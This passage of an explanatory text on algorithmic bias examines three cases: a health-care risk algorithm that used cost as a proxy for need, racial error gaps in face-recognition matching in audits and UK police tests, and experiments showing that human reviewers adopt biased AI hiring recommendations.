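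Comparing selection rates would have missed the problem. Black patients accounted for 11.9% of the yearly records but 17.7% of those the algorithm automatically selected, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to be selected. Under the four-fifths rule, these rates would have indicated a disadvantage for white patients. But Black patients were sicker on average, with 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients, and the algorithm selected fewer of them than that difference warranted.

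### From unequal access to a lower rank

The bias began with unequal access to care. Even patients with insurance may struggle to get to a clinic, find child care or take time off work, and these obstacles are greater for people who are poor. Black patients may also be treated differently once they arrive. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on doctors' perceptions of Black patients' pain tolerance, and on distrust of the health system that some studies trace to the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. They also cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to white doctors. Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure how much each factor contributed at the hospital they studied.

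Patients who get less care have lower health-care costs. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for white patients. Comparing people with the same specific conditions reduced the gap to $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if they were getting treatment late.

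The developers chose cost as the label, and the algorithm predicted it well. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Statisticians call such a score calibrated, because the same score corresponds to about the same average outcome in each group. Anyone who tested the predictions against actual costs would have found very little wrong with them.

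Suppose two patients are equally ill, with the same four chronic conditions. The first patient's care costs $10,000 a year because she sees her specialists regularly. The second patient's care costs $8,000 because the nearest specialist is two bus rides away and she often misses appointments. The program accepts anyone with a predicted cost above $9,000. Even a model that predicts cost perfectly will accept the first patient and leave out the second.

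We can also work out how ill people need to be to get in. If costs rise in proportion to illness, each condition adds $2,500 for patients with the first patient's access to care and $2,000 for patients with the second's. The first group will reach $9,000 at an average of 3.6 conditions, and the second at 4.5. People with poor access therefore have to be 25% sicker to qualify, which is close to the gap at the real hospital. (Real costs don't rise in such a straight line, so the example only roughly reproduces what happened there.)

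This could happen without race as an input. The algorithm's inputs included past spending and past treatment, and someone who got little care last year will probably get little next year. Such inputs make a cost prediction more accurate but can make the ranking by need worse. If the model in the example had only the two patients' diagnoses, its best prediction would be $9,000 for both. Each prediction would be off by $1,000, but the model would correctly rank the patients as equally ill. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the care management case to examine how the choice of inputs matters when the label is biased. Developers usually add any input that improves accuracy, which makes sense only if the label is what they care about.

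Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to see how the gap affected who got a place. They compared white patients just above the cutoff with Black patients just below it. Whenever the Black patient was sicker, they gave that patient the white patient's place, and they repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

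This figure is the percentage of places in the program that would go to Black patients. The paper's abstract describes it as "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help", which sounds as if almost half of all Black patients would get into the program. The figure is also probably higher than any real algorithm would achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the coming year, which nobody knows when the hospital assigns places. The simulation also moved places only from white patients to Black ones.

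Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled people at random within each score band, at the same rates as the doctors, the share would have been 18.3%. Choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9%. The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. But they report a p-value of 0.83 for the difference between 19.2% and 18.3%, so the doctors may not have corrected any of it.

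### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up in the coming year. The table shows how much of each outcome the highest-scoring 3% of patients accounted for, and how many of those patients were Black.

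| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models are reasonably good at finding patients with high costs and patients with many illnesses. But the share of Black patients in the top group almost doubles from the first row to the last, so the choice of model matters more than someone comparing overall accuracy might think.

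Care management increases spending on primary care and home health assistance, and it saves money mostly by preventing the crises that put people in the hospital. Avoidable cost, in the middle row, is therefore a better label than total cost even for a hospital that cares only about its budget, and using it raises the share of Black patients by half.

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found the same problem. Black patients in these data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

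The two teams then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. They kept the same inputs and training process and still left out race. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that developers can fix this kind of bias without new statistical techniques, provided they know enough about medicine to construct a better label. The 84% reduction came from an early experiment, though, and the researchers only hoped that the company would add the improvements to a later version of its product.

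### Systemic or statistical?

This bias is arguably systemic because the disadvantage began with how American health care treats people. If equally ill patients had received equal care, cost would have tracked need equally well for both groups. The developers were also following industry norms. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. *Introducing the Team Card* traces the bias further back, to the definition of the problem, because a health system's choice between reducing costs and widening access can itself reflect old inequities.

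Schwartz and colleagues also seem to favor this reading. They use the case to illustrate how representative data can still lead to biased results. A few pages later, they cite the same research as evidence that a team can address the statistical bias in its data, build a highly accurate algorithm and still harm a social group.

But their glossary supports the statistical reading. Schwartz and colleagues write that measurement bias arises when "features and labels are proxies for desired quantities", which may leave out important factors or add noise that differs between groups. That describes what happened at the hospital well, and they classify measurement bias as statistical. They also ask developers to demonstrate construct validity, the extent to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Medical spending has much less construct validity as a measure of how ill a patient is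 than as a measure of what she will cost.

Medical researchers tend to classify the problem in a similar way. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* treats labeling bias as a type of measurement bias and warns that a proxy outcome may capture access to care instead of disease. The strongest evidence for classifying the problem as statistical comes from the experiment with the manufacturer, in which changing the label removed most of the gap in the scores even though patients' access to care was just as unequal.

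Measurement bias does not fit neatly in the statistical category, however, because the tree lists it under "selection and sampling". The hospital's problem had little to do with sampling, and it persisted in the company's data on 3.7 million people.

Pulse oximeters have a measurement bias that, unlike the one in this case, has a physical cause. They estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, and their accuracy varies with skin color. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, they fail to detect low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. An engineer could look for the fault in the device, though one could still ask why hospitals accepted it. In the health-care algorithm's case, the hospital's billing records correctly showed what each patient's care had cost, and the error came from reading them as a record of illness.

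I would be wary of choosing only one category for a case like this, because the disadvantage was systemic in origin and a statistical step turned it into an error. An auditor who recorded only systemic bias might conclude that the developers could do nothing until access to care improved, while one who recorded only measurement bias might correct the score without asking why equally ill patients were getting less treatment.

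The statistical reading also depends on what the hospital wanted. If it had only wanted to find expensive patients, cost would have been what it meant to measure, so there would have been no measurement bias. The second patient in the example would still have missed out because of her poor access to care, so the systemic reading would still apply.

### Cost labels in 2025 and 2026

Health systems still use cost to decide who needs extra care. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, call it "a common strategy" to direct care management to the patients with the highest predicted medical expenses. California's Department of Health Care Services, which runs the state's Medi-Cal insurance program for people with low incomes, says in its *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2025) that most traditional risk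 models still tend to focus on past cost and use of services. Neither source gives a count, so it's hard to know how much has changed since 2019.

Researchers are still trying to predict cost more accurately. *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models* (2025) notes that about 5% of Americans account for about half of the country's health spending, which explains why insurers are keen to identify those people. Better predictions would not have helped the second patient in the example, whose cost the model already predicted perfectly.

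Cost is sometimes the right thing to predict. Medicare pays private insurers according to how much it expects their members' care to cost, so spending is much closer to what the formula is meant to predict. But Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* points out that the formula, used in a program that spends more than $450 billion a year, learns from historical spending and can perpetuate past disparities. If a group has been getting too little care, a formula based on its past costs may give insurers too little money to provide more.

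One vendor, the actuarial firm Milliman, tested two of its own models on Medicare data and reported no indication of racial bias. The value of such a test depends on what it compares the scores with. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would also have passed a test that compared its scores with cost.

California has built an alternative for Medi-Cal with ten models, five for adults and five for children. They predict problems such as adverse health events and unstable housing. Some predict "underutilization", meaning that someone with a known health problem will not get the recommended care. A cost model might predict low costs for a patient who has a mental health diagnosis but hasn't refilled her prescription, whereas this system can treat the missing refill as a warning sign. Underutilization was one of the main reasons the models rated adults as high-risk.

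In tests on past data, the high-risk group included 23% of the adults who later had one of the predicted problems, and somewhat more than half of the adults in the group had one. The models rely on insurance claims and eligibility records, so they may still miss people who have never seen a doctor about their illness. As of July 2025, the department had not decided whether to formally adopt the system.

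Diagnoses can be a poor label for the same reason as costs. Coots and colleagues give the example of a diabetes model trained on whether a doctor has ever told someone she has the disease. The model would underestimate risk in groups with less access to care. A label that also included blood test results would be much more reliable. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls measurement bias inevitable and considers it most troubling when it skews the labels against a vulnerable group.

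Researchers have therefore been looking for ways to catch a bad label before anyone uses the model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a metric called AEquity to the three labels that Obermeyer and colleagues had compared, and reported that data on just 1,024 patients, balanced by race, was enough to identify the least biased label.

*RISED* (2026) proposes a more direct test of construct validity. Before deploying a model, a hospital would check that the model's scores rank patients by clinical need, with a rank correlation of at least 0.70, and that no group's scores are more than 10 percentage points above or below its average need. The measure of need has to make sense to a clinician and come from outside the model's data, and it can't be derived from the label. The accompanying software warns anyone who tries to use the label itself.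 If the result changes with the choice of measure, *RISED* recommends that the hospital obtain an independent measure of need, but it does not automatically block the model.

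## Face recognition that errs more often for some groups

A face matcher is trained on the same thing its users want to know, which is whether two photographs show the same person, so its developers avoid the problem behind the health-care algorithm. The matcher can still err much more often for some groups than for others, and testers can count these errors if they have photographs of known people.

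### From two photographs to a match

The software first finds the face in a photograph and lines it up, usually by the eyes. A neural network then turns the image into a list of numbers, often several hundred. During training, developers give the network many photographs of the same people and adjust it until photographs of the same person produce similar lists and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. Nobody decides in advance what each number stands for, and most have no simple meaning such as the width of a nose.

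The software compares two faces by computing a similarity score from their lists of numbers. One common method scales each list so that a photograph compared with itself scores 1, then multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Suppose each list has only three numbers. A still from a security camera gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), and two photographs in a police database give (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8).

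still and first photograph: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96

still and second photograph: 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48

Someone then has to choose a threshold. At 0.9, the first pair counts as a match and the second doesn't. If the first pair shows two different people, the result is a false positive, which is called a false match in face recognition.

Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, whereas a police search compares one photograph, called the probe, with every photograph in a database and returns the most similar ones above the threshold. Each comparison could produce a false match, so an error rate that hardly matters on a phone can give the police a long list of the wrong people.

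Software that classifies faces by gender takes a single photograph and outputs a category, such as "female", whereas face-matching software compares one face with others. A company can sell a good matcher and a bad gender classifier, so error rates for one don't apply to the other.

### How the errors become unequal

A network learns whatever distinguishes the people in its training photographs. If nearly all of them are white, it can tell many of them apart by hair and eye color. These vary less in many other populations, so a network that relies on them will produce similar lists of numbers for different people from those populations. This is representation bias, in which the training data contain too few members of a group for the model to learn enough about them. Photography can make the problem worse, because an underexposed picture of dark skin records less detail.

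The threshold turns this difference into errors. Suppose that the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve in each of two groups, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and an average of 0.30 in group A and 0.36 in group B. If the threshold is 0.67 for everyone, about 1 pair in 10,000 will score above it in group A and about 1 in 1,000 in group B. Comparing a probe with 100,000 other people from the same group would then produce about 10 false matches in group A and 100 in group B. The error rates differ this much because the threshold is far out in the tail of the curve, where a small shift in the average greatly changes the share of pairs that score above it.

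A threshold of 0.73 for group B would bring its false match rate down to group A's. But the police would have to know or guess which group the person in each photograph belongs to, and in the United States they would risk a claim that they treat people differently by race. They could instead use 0.73 for everyone, but would then miss more true matches in both groups.

### The audits of 2018 and 2019

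Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru drew wide attention to unequal errors with *Gender Shades* (2018), an audit of gender classification. They found that about 80% of the faces in one existing test set and 86% in another were lighter-skinned. So they built their own test set from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and sorted the faces by skin type using a dermatological scale. They then tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

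| Share of faces misclassified | All | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

A customer who saw only the first column would not have known that two of the products failed for about one in three darker-skinned women. The companies soon released better versions. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM.

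In December 2019, NIST reported how accurately 189 algorithms from 99 developers matched faces across demographic groups (NISTIR 8280). It tested them on about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people, from sources such as mugshots and visa applications. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. For most algorithms, they were highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for people from eastern Europe. Rates of missed matches varied much less, usually by a factor of less than 3.

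Several algorithms developed in China did not have the high false match rates for East Asian faces. This is consistent with training data being the cause, but NIST could not confirm that because it had no access to the companies' training data. NIST also found that some of the most accurate database search algorithms had no detectable gap in false matches. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), a post by a company that sells face comparison software, still gives the range of ten to a hundred times and recommends reporting results separately for each group.

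### What the UK police tests found

British police search the Police National Database about 25,000 times a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The database contains about 19 million photographs of people in custody. The Home Office asked the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to test the search software, which came from the company Cognitec. The results appeared in the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025).

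The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets, to search a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs. The database had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,513 searches, it also contained a photograph of the volunteer, and with no threshold the software ranked the right person first in all but three. But a search with no threshold always returns somebody, so the laboratory also ran 3,914 searches with the volunteer's own photograph removed and counted how often the software returned a wrong person.

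| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong person returned, all searches | Black women | Black men | Asian women | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
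| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate of wrong results was 5.5% for Black volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 0.04% for white volunteers. On these figures, the rate for Black volunteers is almost 140 times the rate for white volunteers. There is clearly a gap, since chance would produce one this large less than once in a thousand times, but its size is much less certain. The standard error of the white rate, which measures how far it might be off by chance, is as large as the rate itself. This happens when every false match comes from photographs of a single volunteer, so one more or one fewer such person would have changed the ratio greatly.

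Some of the gap comes from using one threshold for everyone. At 0.85, the software found the right person in 98.8% of searches for Asian women and returned a wrong one in 0.0%, almost the same as its results for white women at 0.80 (98.6% and 0.1%). None of the five thresholds worked as well for Black women. At 0.85, the software found the right person in 98.0% of searches but still returned a wrong one in 1.2%, and at 0.90 it found the right person in only 90.1%. The test included just 60 Black women, so this is suggestive at best, but the features themselves seem to have separated them from one another less well.

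The highest threshold, 0.90, eliminated false matches but shifted the inequality to missed matches. The software missed 17% of Black men and 1% of Asian men. A missed match does little harm to a suspect, but the police also use these searches to identify people who are missing or dead.

In these searches, a false match harms someone whose photograph is already in the database and who may become a suspect in a crime he had nothing to do with. The wrong person is usually from the same group as the person in the probe, so it also matters whom the police are looking for. The laboratory reweighted its results to match the mix of people in arrest figures, using a threshold of 0.70. Black women accounted for about 1% of those arrests but 9% of the wrong people at the top of the results. White men accounted for 69% of the arrests and 29% of the wrong people. If the police had searched for each group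 equally often, the shares would have been 37% and 4%. The National Physical Laboratory concluded that the mix of probes can affect who turns up in the results more than the algorithm's bias does. (The real database is not balanced in the way the test database was, so none of these percentages describes actual searches.)

### Which threshold to use

The Home Office says that, at the setting the police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned somebody else. The ministry described the software as more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances".

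Police leaders had already tried a higher threshold. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, produced with the Guardian, reported that police leaders had known about the bias for more than a year. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of fewer leads. According to council documents cited in the story, the share of searches that produced a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

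Nobody knows how many of those lost leads were correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about 7 in 100 true matches and removed every false one. But the laboratory used sharp photographs, while the police often use stills from doorbells and street cameras. Poor images lower the scores of true matches, so a high threshold probably loses the police a larger share of them than it did in the laboratory. The forces therefore had reason to want a lower threshold, but the burden fell on the people the software wrongly returned as matches, who were disproportionately Black and Asian.

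The ICO, the national data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

### From a match to an arrest

British police must treat a search result as a lead. A trained operator compares the photographs, and an investigating officer then looks for other evidence. American police departments have had similar rules, but these can fail, as they did in the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit.

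In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. An examiner at the Michigan State Police used a dim still from the shop's security video to search a database that included driver's license photographs. The results included an old license photograph of Williams, a Black man who lived in a nearby suburb. The examiner sent it to the Detroit police with a warning that it was only an investigative lead. A detective put the photograph in a lineup of six and showed the lineup to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not been at the theft. She picked Williams, and the detective obtained a warrant.

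Officers arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and young daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. When detectives showed him the still, he held it next to his face to show them it was someone else. Prosecutors dropped the case. In 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000, and its police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face match or build a lineup from a match without other evidence.

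The lineup rule addresses the weakest step. A face matcher picks out people who look like the thief, so a witness who then chooses the face that looks most like the thief is largely repeating the software's comparison. The detective counted her choice as independent evidence. His trust in the match was a human bias, whatever the software's error rates were. We also can't tell from one case whether the software would have done better if the thief had been white.

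Some critics think police use of face recognition would be unacceptable even with lower error rates. In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) restates the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the technology is too dangerous whether or not it is fully accurate.

### A statistical bias under a systemic heading

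Face matching is the clearest example of statistical bias among the cases in which AI systems treat groups differently. The laboratory knew who was in each photograph, so it could count the errors in each group without using a proxy such as cost or a supervisor's rating, or deciding what anyone deserved or needed. The police can't count errors this way in real searches, because they don't already know who is in the photograph.

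Gender classification is less clear-cut. Buolamwini and Gebru had to infer each politician's gender from names, titles and appearance, and for some people that inference would be wrong.

This may be one reason why Schwartz and colleagues discuss the subject under the heading "Systemic bias in gender identification". But most of the causes they give are not rules or practices of an institution. One is that the physical differences between male and female faces vary with age and ethnic group, so software often takes young boys for girls and older women for men. Another is that unrepresentative training data reduce accuracy, which is a textbook statistical bias. Only their last point, that developers may be unaware of the variety of genders, comes close to describing systemic bias, because a company that offers only two categories has built a social norm into its product.

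Schwartz et al. cite *Gender Shades* for its discussion of skin type and race but leave out its error rates. They summarized that work incorrectly in the version published on March 15, 2022, and corrected the summary nine days later.

Companies sold face recognition products that failed for a third of darker-skinned women, which suggests that their usual checks before release did not cover that group separately. The standard test sets would not have helped much, since few of the faces in them were dark-skinned.

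The British police also had alternatives. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* noted that the national database used a 2020 version of the software, which Cognitec had since updated several times, and that NIST's continuing tests showed improvements. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police had a different algorithm, made by NEC. Science and Technology in Policing's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* reported that a test of it found no variation between groups in searches of this kind. An engineer would locate the bias in Cognitec's 2020 software, but police forces and a ministry kept using that software and chose the lower threshold.

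### How far the gaps have closed

The Home Office has bought a replacement from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and found that, at thresholds from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's scale, the software identified the right person every time and never returned a wrong one, for any group.

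Gaps reappear outside that range, but they are smaller than Cognitec's. When the new software's threshold was low enough for 2.0% of all searches to return a wrong person, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women. The laboratory could not rule out that this difference was due to chance. At a threshold where Cognitec's overall rate was similar, 2.7%, its rates for the same groups were 9.9% and 0.1%. At very high thresholds, the new software missed more Black women than Black men, while Cognitec's missed more Black men.

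An algorithm with a perfect score on this test could still make some errors in practice. If its true error rate were about 1 in 1,300, it would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 3,914 searches. The uncertainty is greater than this calculation suggests, because many of the searches used photographs of the same people. The national database is also about a hundred times as large as the one in the test, so each search has many more chances of a false match, and the probe images will often be worse. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) overstates the test's results when it describes the new algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias".

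Police forces can start using the new algorithm in 2027. In November 2026, the police inspectorate reported that the existing one was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarizes the findings, which include officers searching with blurred images and images containing several faces, practices that better training data will not fix.

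The same questions apply to cameras that scan crowds in real time. Essex Police paused its use of them after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Police in Western Australia reported nine incorrect alerts in a trial that scanned 1.38 million faces, or about one for every 150,000. That rate doesn't show whether the nine people came disproportionately from one group.

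The British government plans to require independent testing for bias by age, gender and race in any such technology that the police use. It also plans a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using a system. The police will still decide the settings. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that the initial settings will draw on the laboratory's evidence, and that the police can later consider changing them nationally as "a matter of operational policy".

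## People who decide with an AI recommendation in front of them

A Detroit detective trusted a false match and had Robert Williams arrested. Police forces, courts and employers usually count on someone in the detective's position to catch the software's mistakes. But other people's judgments have already shaped the recommendation that person sees. Human bias can therefore enter both before and after the software produces its output.

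### Judgments that go into the data

*Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* (Vakali and Tantalaki, 2024) traces faults in training data to mental shortcuts that psychologists have studied since the 1970s. One is availability, judging how common or important something is by how easily examples come to mind. A team may therefore use the dataset it already has instead of a more suitable one. Another is representativeness, judging by resemblance to a familiar type. Developers of face recognition may assume that photographs from developed countries represent the whole world, because people overestimate how much of the world resembles them. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, can then keep the team from checking. The paper draws on earlier research and does not measure how often each shortcut leads to each fault.

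Annotator bias, a systematic lean in labels that comes from the people who assign them, is easier to measure because researchers can show the same item to different people. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues had people of varied backgrounds and politics rate how toxic social media posts were. More conservative annotators, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A company that hired mostly such annotators could end up with a filter that lets anti-Black insults through and removes ordinary posts by Black users.

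Developers often collect several ratings for each post and go with the majority. This removes many random slips, but it strengthens a lean that most annotators share. Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of calling a certain harmless post toxic. If three of them rate it independently, the chance that at least two call it toxic is:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

With five annotators the figure rises to 68%, and with many more it approaches 100%.

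### How a recommendation shifts a judgment

Once a system has produced an output, the main worry is automation bias, the tendency to rely on that output too heavily. Green (2021) explains in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that this bias can lead to errors of omission or commission. A recruiter makes an error of omission if she overlooks a good application because the software did not flag it. She makes an error of commission if she interviews someone the software recommends even though his application shows that he can't do the job.

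Vakali and Tantalaki classify automation bias as a kind of anchoring, in which the recommendation is the starting point. Confirmation bias can add to the effect, since a recruiter who has seen a high score may look for the applicant's strengths and skim over the gaps.

An accuracy figure can hide this shift. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) separates how well people distinguish strong cases from weak ones from how much evidence they want before saying yes. Suppose a recruiter hires 80 of 100 strong applicants and 20 of 100 weak ones, so 80% of her decisions are right. Favorable recommendations then lead her to require less evidence, and she hires 90 of the strong applicants and 34 of the weak ones. She is still right 78% of the time, and her ability to tell strong applicants from weak ones hasn't changed (assuming the evidence for each follows a bell curve of the same width). But if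 the software recommends only members of group A, she now requires less evidence for them than for everyone else.

In the experiment, recommendations acted as a "moving anchor" that shifted how much evidence people wanted. People performed about as well with recommendations as with a design that helped them test their own hypotheses. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling cases apart, but recommendations still shifted how much evidence they wanted.

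### The University of Washington hiring experiment

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how far a racially biased AI system can sway people's hiring choices. The researchers analyzed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online in the United States. The 16 jobs included well-paid ones, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, and low-paid ones, such as housekeeper and usher.

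For each decision, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. Their names and student group memberships indicated their race. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and including him helped disguise the purpose of the study and showed which participants weren't paying attention. Anyone who left him out had to choose two men of one race and one of the other, and the researchers recorded which race had the majority.

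Each participant made four decisions, the first with no recommendation. The other three came in random order, with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The neutral system recommended one man of each race, and the severely biased one recommended only the two men of one race. For moderate bias, the researchers copied the rates at which three real language models had favored white men, or reversed those rates. No model ran during the experiment, so the researchers could control exactly what people saw.

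The table shows how often the system's recommendations, and then people's choices, favored white men.

| Recommendations | System, high-paid jobs | People, high-paid jobs | System, low-paid jobs | People, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for white men | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias against white men | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
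| Severe bias for white men | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe bias against white men | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

People showed no significant preference when they had no recommendation or a neutral one. When the system was moderately biased, their choices were about as biased as its recommendations. The paper's headline figure, that people chose the group the system favored up to 90% of the time, applies only to severe bias in high-paid jobs. In low-paid jobs, the figure was about 85%.

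Wilson and colleagues say that people "almost exactly replicate" the system's biases, which slightly overstates the evidence for moderate bias. They found no significant difference between people's rates and the system's, but each of the 12 estimates was based on an average of about 127 decisions, so they could easily have missed a small difference. For low-paid jobs, the 70.4% under moderate bias was also not significantly different from the 53.7% under neutral advice. The evidence that people follow severe bias is much stronger.

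In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson says people accepted the system's biases "unless bias is obvious". But most people followed a system that recommended both white men and neither of two equally qualified Black men, which is about as obvious as bias can be in a single decision. Moderate bias is harder to spot, because each participant saw it only once and one shortlist that favors white men proves very little. An employer with records of thousands of recommendations could find the pattern in minutes.

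Having a low opinion of the AI's advice did not reliably protect people from its bias. Among those who called the advice poor, severe bias against white men still lowered the chance of a white majority in high-paid jobs by about 45 percentage points. Among those who called it unimportant, severe bias that fit common stereotypes, such as white men in high-paid jobs, changed choices by only 4 points on average, but equally severe bias that went against the stereotypes changed them by 49 points. They may have recognized only the kind of bias they expected, though the analysis was exploratory.

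Some participants, chosen at random, first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures when, for example, "white" and "high status" share a key, compared with when "Black" and "high status" do. For high-paid jobs, people who took the test first chose Black and Hispanic candidates about 13% more often. The university's article reports this as a 13% drop in bias, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The figure also combines decisions made with and without recommendations, so it does not show that the test helped people resist AI recommendations in particular. People's scores did not predict their choices, so the test may have worked by getting them to think about race. It may also have revealed the study's purpose.

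The participants were not professional recruiters, and nobody got or lost a job because of their choices. The four main candidates were also equally qualified, so following the advice did not mean choosing a worse candidate, and someone in a hurry could sensibly use a recommendation to break the tie. The experiment therefore shows that human reviewers can fail to filter out an AI's bias, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would reject a recommendation that was clearly wrong on the merits.

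Experience may not help much. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) recounts an earlier study of AI-assisted recruiting in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. The researchers called this "falling asleep at the wheel".

### How much bias a reviewer removes

Suppose an employer has many pairs of equally good applicants, one from group A and one from group B. Its software recommends the applicant from group A in 80% of pairs. Reviewers follow the software 90% of the time and otherwise choose evenly. Group A's share of the jobs is then:

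0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77

The reviewers have reduced group A's share by only 3 percentage points. Group B gets 23% of the jobs, so its selection rate is 0.30 times group A's, far below the four-fifths threshold. To reach that threshold, group A's share would have to fall to about 56%, so reviewers could follow the software at most 18% of the time. An employer would have little reason to buy software that its staff followed so rarely.

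The 90% in the Washington experiment measures how often reviewers agreed with the software, which can include agreement by chance. A reviewer who follows the software 80% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly in each pair will agree with it 90% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5). If reviewers followed the software in the example 80% of the time, group A would get 74% of the jobs.

### Automation bias or selective adherence?

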